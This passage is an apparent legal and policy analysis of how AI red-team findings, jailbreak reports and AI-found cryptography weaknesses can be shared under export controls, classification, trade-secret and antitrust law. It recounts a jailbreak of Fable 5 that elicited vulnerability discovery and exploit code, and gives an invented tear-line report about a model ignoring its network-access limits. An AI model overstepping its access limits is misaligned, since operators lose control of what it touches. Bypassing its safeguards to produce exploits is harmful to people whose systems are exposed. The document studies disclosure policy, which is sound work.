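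### The exclusions for people who fix flaws

The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinate their export controls, agreed the hacking-tool entries in 2013. When BIS proposed matching American rules in 2015, it received almost 300 comments, many of them hostile. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2021) recounts critics' objections that the text covered more than anyone had intended, required licences for ordinary defensive work and could severely hinder research. The United States then renegotiated the entries with the other members. In December 2017 the members excluded from the controls know-how that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response", and BIS wrote both exclusions into American rules in 2021.

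Vulnerability disclosure means reporting a vulnerability to, or analysing it with, "individuals or organizations responsible for conducting or coordinating remediation", in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means giving such individuals or organizations the information they need to deal with a cybersecurity incident. Both definitions depend on the recipient's role and the sender's purpose, not on the recipient's nationality.

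The exclusions cover know-how but not tools. A sender attaching a listed attack tool must rely on the licence exception ACE, which doesn't cover exports to most government bodies in the countries of concern, even when the purpose is to fix a flaw. Under these entries, an American researcher could explain a flaw to China's national computer emergency team but would need a licence to send the team a listed attack tool.

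### Does a jailbreak report fit?

The exclusions date from five years before ChatGPT, and their drafters had ordinary software in mind. Usually this doesn't matter. BIS does not control information about the discovery of a vulnerability, so a sender can normally share a jailbreak prompt and a description of its effects without any exclusion. (The BIS answers do discuss "jailbreaking", but they mean mobile phones.)

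A sender needs the exclusion when the report also explains how to build intrusion software, perhaps because it reproduces the model's answer in full. The jailbreak must then count as a vulnerability. BIS describes a vulnerability as a weakness in a vendor's software or hardware, and a safeguard that users can bypass with prompts seems to fit. The definition requires only that the sender is trying to get the flaw resolved. Developers do block particular techniques, even if they can't fully resolve jailbreaks because new ones keep appearing.

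Recipients are harder to fit into the definition. The model's developer qualifies, and a rival whose model has the same flaw probably does too, because it has its own product to fix. BIS also gives bug-bounty organisers and computer emergency response teams as examples. A safety institute that tests models but does not fix them would have to argue that it "coordinates" remediation, which is plausible if it passes findings to developers and follows up. An academic who collects jailbreaks for a dataset does not qualify, although the rule on fundamental research may protect work meant for publication.

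The biggest gap is that the exclusions apply only to the cyber entries. An American tester who gets a French or Chinese model to explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen has no equivalent protection, even when reporting to the one company that can fix the problem. The tester needs no licence if the answer only repeats a textbook, but the most alarming answers go further. Until governments close this gap, for instance with a general licence for safety findings, the tester can describe the topic and severity, send the prompt, and let the developer reproduce the answer on its own machines.

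### Europe and China

The EU's 2021 Dual-Use Regulation incorporates the Wassenaar list, including its hacking-tool entries and the same two exclusions. Member states issue the licences. Emailing listed know-how to someone outside the EU is an export, and so is putting it on a server for them to open. But the EU has no general deemed-export rule, so a Chinese engineer in a Paris office may normally read what her French colleagues read. This makes a mixed-nationality red team easier to run in the EU than in the United States.

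China does not belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement and has not agreed to its exclusions. Its 2020 Export Control Law covers controlled items that leave the country and those that Chinese citizens or organisations supply to foreigners, so it can have much the same effect as the American deemed-export rule. Since 2020, a separate catalogue of restricted technologies has included some AI techniques, such as certain kinds of speech recognition and personalised recommendation. A report on how a model failed is unlikely to reveal these techniques, but it might if it also explains how the developer built the model.

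### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Before June 2026, the US government had applied export controls to AI chips and, briefly and formally but not in practice, to model weights, but had never used them to cut off access to a running model.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The government learned of the researchers' report.

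On 12 June, a letter from the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, in the United States or abroad, from using two of its models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company complained that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Because Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, it switched both models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning or any contractual remedy.

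The administration's account comes largely from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. In Rozenshtein's summary of it, a partner that both sides trusted demonstrated the jailbreak, officials asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks called the order a reluctant last resort and compared what the jailbreak unlocked to a working cyber weapon. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler said that this work belonged elsewhere in the Commerce Department and named CAISI. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order.

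Officials may also have acted because they feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a single-source news report mentioned in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026). Anthropic said nobody had raised this with it. Hoefer also notes that a security researcher who saw the Amazon work called it defensive research and rejected the word "jailbreak".

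Anthropic's main defence is a set of tests on weaker models. Its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced it. This is good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers little they lacked, but weaker evidence about what more determined people might have unlocked with the same method. Anthropic says that the method exposed none of Mythos's special abilities, but it has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and the letter included no findings to compare it with.

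According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them and agrees that they are "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, the government's own testers thought highly of safeguards that the Commerce Department had just treated as inadequate. Both views could be correct, because strong safeguards may still have a weakness, but CAISI's reported view counts somewhat against Kessler's account. It would be stronger evidence if it came directly from CAISI.

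On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly eased the restrictions in a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. He reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, presumably because Commerce could name everyone who would get it.

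The government withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 worldwide the next day. By then it had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding.

The order interfered with the kind of testing that had prompted it. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch. While the order lasted, the institute's British staff could not have used the model to check Amazon's finding or Anthropic's repair unless Anthropic obtained a licence. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign researchers. Rozenshtein warned at the time that such controls could shut out some of the people needed to fix the problem.

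### Is access to a hosted model an export?

When someone in Toronto sends Fable a question, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and only its answer crosses the border. The US Commerce Department can require a licence for this access only if it counts as an export or, for foreigners inside the United States, as a "release" of technology.

In the letter, Commerce relied on a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, and on a power to place interim controls on emerging technology. The law firm Mayer Brown considers it unprecedented to apply the military intelligence rule to every foreigner. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that Commerce did not identify any controlled item that the models are needed to develop, produce or use.

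Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, considers the government's authority plausible but distinguishes three things it might be controlling: model weights, dangerous answers and all access to the model. A control on weights is the easiest to justify because weights are the technology itself, but it would affect almost no one except Anthropic's foreign employees, since users never receive the weights. A control on dangerous answers is arguable, since instructions for a cyberattack may be information that someone needs to use a controlled item. A ban on all access is the hardest to defend because the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

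Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. A user sees neither the weights nor the source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The government would probably reply that users can distil a model by training a copy on large numbers of its answers, as Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The essay answers that a skilled engineer can also laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, yet the deemed-export rule exempts finished programs. This is a fair reading of the text, though the analogy weakens if distillation takes much less work than reconstructing code. The essay accepts that Rozenshtein's theory about answers would avoid the problem, because the user plainly receives each one. But Commerce's letter named the models, not their answers.

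BIS's own record also counts against the order. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 in which BIS said that remote access to hosted software is not an export if no code or technology is transferred. In its cybersecurity answers, BIS likewise says that a professional who runs a hacking tool for a foreign client from an American server exports nothing. (That example isn't quite parallel, because foreign users of Fable operate the model themselves.) In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS power over remote access. Its members evidently thought that BIS lacked, or might lack, this power.

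On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, asked a federal judge in Washington to annul the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. Legion dropped the case once access was restored, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the court did not rule on the question.

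BIS has since regulated one form of remote access. Under its rule of 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use the chips to provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold equals roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, far more than testing a chatbot requires, and the licence covers the chips rather than a user's session. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows BIS's older position on hosted software without entirely overturning it.

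A foreign researcher with an ordinary account on an American model therefore still has good reason to think she needs no licence to use it, but her access is less secure than it was. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary testing process in the June executive order.

### Does the case deter people from reporting jailbreaks?

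Within days after someone reported a jailbreak, hundreds of millions of people lost access to a product. The next person to find one might well hesitate to report it. A researcher may not want to cut off hospitals and companies over a flaw of uncertain importance, and a foreign researcher could lose her own access by reporting it. Researchers also can't predict the outcome because, as Hoefer points out, the government has published no standard for which findings lead to which restrictions.

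Hoefer describes two standards officials might adopt. They could ask whether a model gives an adversary something new, in which case most jailbreaks would have no consequences. Or they could act whenever a sensitive capability is present, whatever other models can do. The case for acting early is that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. But nearly every frontier model has some sensitive capability, so under the second standard almost any serious report might lead to an order. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry.

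The order, however, imposed nothing on Amazon or its researchers. The administration says Anthropic's response to the report did more to cause the order than the report itself, and a developer who believes this has a reason to take the next report more seriously. Anthropic has also made reporting easier since then. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report flaws, promised to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock, and began drafting a shared severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon and others. Amazon's participation suggests that the episode did not end cooperation between the two companies.

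Disclosure in general did not stop either. OpenAI revealed in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. These cases are weak evidence about jailbreaks, however, because each had an outside victim that might have disclosed the incident first. A jailbreak that only its discoverer knows about is much easier to keep quiet. Comparing the number of reports before and after June would be a better test, although the new HackerOne programme would probably raise the count by itself.

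The claim that export controls deter reporting is weakest for an independent researcher who writes to a developer, because a developer can't issue an export order and has good reason to want the report. It is more convincing for developers and their business partners deciding whether to tell a government. A developer that voluntarily reports a jailbreak in its own model now has to consider that officials may respond by requiring a licence, under a standard that nobody outside the government has seen.

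## Security classification and telling one government first

When a developer takes a finding to its own government, the government can classify part of it, in addition to any licence requirement, and then decide who abroad may hear of that part. Outsiders often can't check that decision, because the test scores, the threshold for concern and the reasons for secrecy may be classified too.

### How a finding becomes secret

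Most American classification rests on Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009. An official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it, and only if its release could damage national security. If a company finds a flaw in its own model using its own staff and money, officials normally cannot classify the finding. Telling the government about the flaw does not by itself change that, though officials may classify their own analysis of it.

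If the NSA tests a model on a copy of a military network, the government owns the results and can classify the tasks, the score and even the fact that the model succeeded. The developer may then be unable to learn what its own model did.

A report that quotes or paraphrases secret material is as secret as that material. Suppose a company's testers write that a model can help jam a certain type of radio, and an official adds which army units depend on that radio. The company can still send its own finding abroad if export controls permit, but not the combined report. Officials may also classify a collection of harmless facts that together reveal something none of them reveals alone.

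A stricter rule applies to nuclear information. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about designing nuclear weapons or producing their fuel is *Restricted Data* unless the government has declassified it. This applies even if no official has marked the information and its author has never seen any secret. In 1979 the government used this rule to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb whose author said he had used only unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so no higher court decided whether the rule can constitutionally bind a private author.

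A model's answer could fall under the same rule. A red-teamer who gets a chatbot to describe a weapon component usually can't tell whether the description is correct, and an official who confirmed it might reveal a secret. It is safest to leave the answer out of the report and ask the Department of Energy, which administers the rule, how to proceed. Companies and the government can still exchange some information. When Anthropic and the department's nuclear security agency built a filter for dangerous nuclear conversations in 2025, the agency gave the company's staff a list of warning signs classified at a level it could share with them.

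### Clearances, security agreements and originator control

A person needs a clearance, a work-related need to know and a signed nondisclosure agreement to read classified information. The United States gives clearances only to its citizens, with rare and limited exceptions. In the Seattle red team described earlier, the Indian citizen with permanent residence could read the export-controlled note but normally not a classified one.

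Governments usually sign a general security agreement before they exchange secrets. Each promises to protect the other's information about as well as its own, to use it only for the agreed purpose, and not to share it with anyone else without consent. The United States has such agreements with dozens of countries. These agreements allow exchange but don't require it, so a country that has signed one may still receive nothing. Sharing Restricted Data requires a separate agreement, which Britain has had since 1958 and most countries lack.

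This last promise, originator control, can leave a safety institute less able to help a developer than if it had found the flaw itself. If Britain's AI Security Institute finds a flaw in a French company's model, it can warn the company immediately, but if it learns of the flaw from a classified American report, it needs American consent first. If its own testers later find the flaw independently, they may struggle to prove that they didn't rely on the report. An institute that expects to warn developers therefore has a reason to refuse some classified briefings, or to keep the staff who attend them out of its testing.

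### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's order against Fable 5. The executive order gives security agencies a central role in assessing frontier models and provides several ways for findings to reach the government. The table, based on the order's text in the Federal Register (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), shows what another country's safety institute could learn from each of them.

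| Part of the order | What it sets up | What a foreign institute can learn | What it can't count on learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified benchmarking, section 3(a) | A process for testing models' cyber abilities; the NSA's director decides which are "covered frontier models" | That the process exists, and perhaps, from a developer, that its model is covered | The tasks, scores and threshold |
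| Sharing of assessments, section 3(a) | Agencies share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate" | Whatever the agencies choose to release | Any particular assessment |
| Early access, section 3(b) | Developers may give the government up to 30 days with a covered model before other trusted partners get it | What the developer shows the institute directly | What the government found |
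| AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, section 2(d) | A Treasury-led body that finds and checks software flaws and coordinates patches | The patches, once software makers publish them | Flaws that still await a patch |

The words "as appropriate" let the agencies decide. The order does not limit "researchers" to Americans, but it names no foreign recipient and gives nobody a right to enforce it in court. A British tester would need an unclassified version or a classified transfer between the two governments.

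The early-access scheme gives the American government access before anyone else outside the company. Officials also help the developer choose which trusted partners get access next, so a foreign institute may depend on them for early access. But the scheme is voluntary, and its text does not forbid a developer from giving a foreign institute access on the same day as the American government.

The clearinghouse handles software flaws, including those that AI finds, rather than jailbreaks. A foreign institute would hear of these flaws late, but patches for widely used software eventually reach users everywhere, and a skilled engineer can often work out the flaw by comparing the old code with the new.

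The deadlines were 2 July for the clearinghouse and 1 August for the benchmarking and early access. Evidence of what has followed is indirect and comes mainly from journalists. *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) relays an Axios report that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally delays them. The administration has reportedly rejected or pulled back several models, and Axios' co-founder Jim VandeHei compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime. The account does not connect these reviews to the order, so they may rest on informal pressure or on other powers.

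If it is right, practice has moved some way from the text. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models, but this does not limit powers from other sources, as the Fable order soon showed. The law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* warned that the voluntary arrangements might become a standard of care, the level of caution that courts expect of a company. The more immediate problem for foreign institutes is that when a model's release is delayed, they can't tell whether American testers found a danger that they should be looking for too.

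### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were testing what their unreleased models could do in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps web traffic, payments and messages private. The models helped find weaknesses in systems used around the world. The attacks themselves were the best proof of the models' ability, so it was hard to separate what could be shared across borders from what could not.

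Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers had found the weaknesses separately, reported them promptly to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They said the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the standards for *post-quantum cryptography*, a newer kind designed to withstand quantum computers.

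The week had already been confusing for the public. On 30 November Anthropic published unrelated research on a theoretical attack against the new standards. On 2 December the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, citing private disclosures by AI companies. The same day, the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", as Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds*. The two messages are compatible, since military secrets may need protection for decades and a card payment does not, but many readers thought they contradicted each other.

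The order in which people learned of the findings was roughly this:

| Who | How they learned | What they then told the public |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA and CAISI | From the companies, in talks that began in the summer | That some cryptography in use was affected, and what to replace it with |
| Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) | From its American partner, through classified channels | That the discovery was new, valid and no immediate threat |
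| Cloudflare, which carries much of the web's traffic | From a briefing whose date and source its chief executive did not give | To assume that the two most common older methods were affected |
| Everyone else | From the announcements of 2 December onwards | |

The summer talks concerned the models' fast progress in the relevant mathematics, and the specific weaknesses may have been found later. But one unnamed source in *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, said Anthropic had paused such work by October. The NSA therefore probably knew of something serious about two months before it warned the public.

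Britain was told about the threat, but with restrictions. The NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. Asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, he said those questions were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse did not cite a rule, but this is how an official bound by originator control would answer. He could assure British companies that the problem was real, but he did not tell them where it was.

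Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, was more specific in a post quoted by Tsai (2026) in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two older methods, was affected. Tsai also quotes the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda, who concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. A British bank could therefore learn more from two people's posts than from its own government, but it could not tell whether Prince was revealing part of his briefing or just being cautious.

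It is less clear whether the NSA briefed other governments before the American announcement. *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Australian agencies joined the call for a faster switch. Germany's cybersecurity agency made a similar recommendation on 3 December (*BSI empfiehlt zügigen Umstieg auf quantensichere Kryptografie*, 2026), and Canada's published guidance two days later. These statements don't prove that the NSA had briefed any of these governments, because any competent agency could have written them after reading the announcement.

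Experts were divided in the same way. The security researcher Soghoian understands that those who know the details have sworn to keep them secret and would lose access to information if they spoke (*Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, 2026). NIST, which sets civilian cryptography standards, issued one short statement that named no algorithms and did not seem to address the private findings.

### The pause and the argument against it

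Reuters' sources say Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request. Constantin, relying on Axios, is less certain that all three did. The NSA has also shared proposed rules with the companies. These would require security clearances for sensitive work, limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses with commercial models, and give the agency a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether the rules would be binding or who would enforce them.

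These proposals would be a bigger change for foreign researchers than the December secrecy. AI companies employ cryptographers from many countries, and most of them could not get an American clearance. One source told Reuters that some might lose the right to read their own work if it were classified. The export-control order in June had already cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from a product.

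Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued on a podcast that encryption is a special case because the state has a strong interest in it, and that officials are right to decide who sees what and when.

Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, argued against slowing the research in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026). She accepts careful disclosure but argues that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories, so a pause would stop the people who would report a weakness without stopping those who would exploit it. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in their joint statement and added that cryptographic systems earn trust by surviving repeated attempts to break them.

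The companies have a commercial interest in this argument, but the case partly supports it. Two rival laboratories separately found weaknesses within months of each other. It is unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones, but if they did, a third laboratory could presumably find them too. One Reuters source said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and noted estimates that Chinese models are only 90 days behind American ones. If that gap also holds for cryptography, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead.

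The argument is strong against a long halt but much weaker against a short one that gives defenders time to start replacing what is broken. It also does not require anyone to publish a working method. Altman and Goldwasser are partly answering different questions, since a government could have the right to decide and still decide badly.

### Tear-line reports

Governments have an old tool for warning people who may not see a secret. A *tear-line report* puts the secret account at the top and, below a line, a summary written so that the recipient can detach it and pass it on. The summary gives the substance and leaves out the sources and methods. Here is an invented example about an imaginary model:

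> **SECRET. Recipients may not pass this on without the originator's consent.**
>
> *(Two pages describe the test tasks, the scores, the network that the testers copied, and how they got past the safeguards.)*
>
> **– – – – – tear here – – – – –**
>
> **UNCLASSIFIED. Recipients may share this with any AI developer or safety institute.**
>
> Government testers have found that the AI model Heron 3 sometimes ignores limits on its network access during tasks that last several hours. We rate this as serious but know of no case outside testing. Until the developer releases a fix, operators should require a person's approval before the model connects to a new system. Developers of similar models should check their logs for unapproved connections during long tasks. The duty officer at the address below can answer questions.

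The lower part identifies the model, the failure and its severity, and includes instructions for two groups of readers. A safety institute in Singapore could act on it without a clearance or a security agreement. Because the institute could not check the claim against the evidence, it would have to rely on the sender's reputation or run its own test.

Whoever writes the secret report should write the summary at the same time. A foreign recipient who gets only the secret report can't write its own summary without the originating agency's approval, because originator control also covers paraphrases. By the time the agency approves one, the warning may be out of date.

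Useful advice can also reveal classified information. In its guidance of 2 December, the NSA told operators which encryption methods to remove, and Valsorda based his conclusion about elliptic curves partly on that list. Anyone writing a tear line has to accept some disclosure, because a summary that reveals nothing about the problem is unlikely to help anyone fix it.

### Secrecy while systems are unpatched

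The case for secrecy is unusually strong in cryptography because replacing a mathematical method means changing equipment and software all over the world, whereas a company can patch a browser in days. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and Britain's deadline for its highest-priority systems is the end of 2030. Publishing the attack today would give it to criminals and hostile states years before many victims could protect themselves.

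Countries outside the circle also received the most useful information, the remedy, on the same day as everyone else. That remedy, moving to post-quantum cryptography, is the right response whichever older method is weak.

But they can't set priorities, so a central bank that can afford to replace only half of its encryption next year has to guess which half. Soghoian fears that worried organisations will rush the change and cause failures of their own. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat to the public'* (Johnson, 2026) describes how "increasingly dire speculation" filled the gap. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that Bitcoin's price also plunged as investors tried to make sense of the warnings.

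Delay also harms the governments that are told later. The NSA warns that adversaries already collect encrypted data to read later, so a government that doesn't know its encryption is weak exposes more secrets each month. The agency that controls the details also breaks other countries' codes, so a government that hasn't been given them has to consider that it may be a target. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses but offers no evidence that it did. Axios reports that the NSA warned the public sooner than even the companies had expected, which suggests it didn't.

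Withholding the method seems right, but withholding the names of the affected algorithms from other countries' cybersecurity agencies is harder to defend. The names would help attackers decide where to look, but published guesses from well-informed people such as Prince and Valsorda already point them in much the same direction, while defenders still lack a confirmed answer. Soghoian proposes that the government brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and that NIST rather than the NSA speak publicly for the government. This would help a country with no security agreement more than another classified briefing among allies would. A publication date would also help, but the companies' joint statement does not give one.

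## Trade secrets, competition law and liability

Private law can delay the sharing of a finding even when no government restricts it. The tester may have promised the developer to keep the finding secret, or the developer's lawyers may expect an opponent to use it in court. The developer can easily waive its own secrecy rights, but it must still comply with competition law, and third parties can still sue.

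### Testers' contracts and who decides on redactions

American law treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A jailbreak that a researcher finds through an ordinary account rarely qualifies, because trade-secret law lets people work out how a product behaves by using it. The developer's terms of use may still forbid the testing, though some developers promise not to enforce them against people who report in good faith.

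Outside testers with special access have less freedom to publish. They may see unreleased models, internal monitoring results and staff surveys, but usually under a confidentiality agreement that lets the developer remove information before publication.

*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and discloses the terms for redacting the assessment. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, in redactions "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other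 AI developers". METR added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the confidential information.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, since a rival could learn a lot from a record of what had sped up the company's research. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts most need to see evidence when it is ambiguous. A foreign safety institute can read METR's conclusion but can't test whether it would have reached the same one.

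A right to redact could also be used to suppress criticism, though there is little sign of that here. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same terms, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Outside testing also does not always involve heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and except where it said otherwise, no further redactions mattered to its conclusions. That report was about agents acting against their developers' wishes, which probably reveals less to competitors than the speed of a company's research does.

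Confidentiality agreements matter even more when the tester wants to warn someone abroad. A US statute protects people who confidentially reveal a trade secret to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report a suspected violation of law. It doesn't mention foreign officials, and many dangerous flaws break no law anyway. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive is broader, because it protects people who reveal wrongdoing in the general public interest and doesn't limit whom they may tell. A tester in California who wants to warn a German agency should therefore get permission in the contract, before testing starts. A clause might read:

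> Twenty-four hours after telling the developer about a serious flaw, the tester may tell the safety institutes listed in Annex A that it has found the flaw, which model has it and what users should do. The developer may remove only the kinds of information listed in Annex B. The tester may say publicly how much the developer removed and whether the tester's conclusions depend on the removed information.

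Under the first sentence, the developer cannot veto urgent warnings. The last sentence is close to what METR obtained. A developer may refuse all of this, and a tester with no other access to the model has little bargaining power.

### Why rivals hesitate to talk

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbid agreements between companies that restrict competition. Exchanging information can break these rules if it helps rivals predict each other's behaviour. The EU rule can apply to an exchange at a single meeting, and to companies based outside the EU if the exchange has effects there.

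The competition-law risk depends on what the companies discuss. A jailbreak prompt reveals nothing about prices or plans. Test results for an unreleased model are riskier to share, because they may reveal what the company will launch and roughly when. An agreement to delay models until every company has fixed a flaw is riskier still, since it limits what customers can buy. A safety motive may not make such an agreement lawful. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work.

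The current dispute is about slowing AI development rather than sharing findings. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work need not wait for one.

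Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement. Since 2007 the US Supreme Court has required plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest companies agreed, rather than just behaved alike. But even a weak case costs money to defend, and a successful private plaintiff can recover three times its losses. A cautious lawyer might therefore cancel a useful meeting about jailbreaks because of an unrelated lawsuit.

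Altman's view has some support. Frontier Model Forum members have exchanged findings since March 2025 without a special waiver, under legal arrangements that the Forum says it designed to comply with antitrust law. The US Justice Department and the FTC also said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Amodei's request makes more sense for talks about pacing development, which neither precedent covers.

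In *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance is quicker to write than an exemption and less open to abuse by companies that want to limit competition. But it doesn't bind private plaintiffs such as the subscribers. An exemption passed by Congress could stop their lawsuits in American courts, though it would have no effect on the European Commission.

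### When a report becomes evidence

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, and a court can order a company to produce documents it controls, wherever it keeps them. A plaintiff suing a Canadian developer in Texas could therefore obtain the developer's report to a British safety institute. The developer couldn't keep the report out of the trial as hearsay, because the hearsay rule doesn't exclude a party's own statements when the other side offers them as evidence.

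Companies often have lawyers commission the investigation to try to keep its findings from plaintiffs. This didn't work for Capital One after its 2019 data breach. A federal court ordered it to hand over a security firm's report because the bank would have commissioned a similar one without any lawsuit. Most American courts also hold that once a company gives a privileged document to a government, it can no longer withhold that document from private plaintiffs. It is safer to send a document with only the facts and the fix, and to keep the lawyers' view of who was to blame in a separate one.

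Freedom-of-information laws can also make a report public. Anyone, including a foreign competitor, can ask an American agency for a report it holds. The agency may refuse if the report contains trade secrets or commercial information that the company keeps confidential. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so Britain's freedom-of-information law covers its files. Under that law, officials must weigh commercial harm against the public interest in disclosure, although a separate exemption protects information they received in confidence. A report sent to both governments could become public under either law, so the sender should agree confidentiality terms with each recipient before sending it. Regulators often have their own confidentiality duties.

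### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

The U.S. Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 already deals with most of these fears, but only for cybersecurity. Companies that exchange "cyber threat indicators" under the Act's rules do not break antitrust law, although this exemption doesn't cover exchanges about prices or future competitive plans. Courts must promptly dismiss lawsuits over sharing that follows the rules. Companies that send indicators to the federal government don't lose legal privilege or trade-secret protection. Officials must withhold the indicators from freedom-of-information requests and may not use them to take enforcement action against the sender's lawful activities, but may use them to prosecute some crimes, including computer fraud and espionage.

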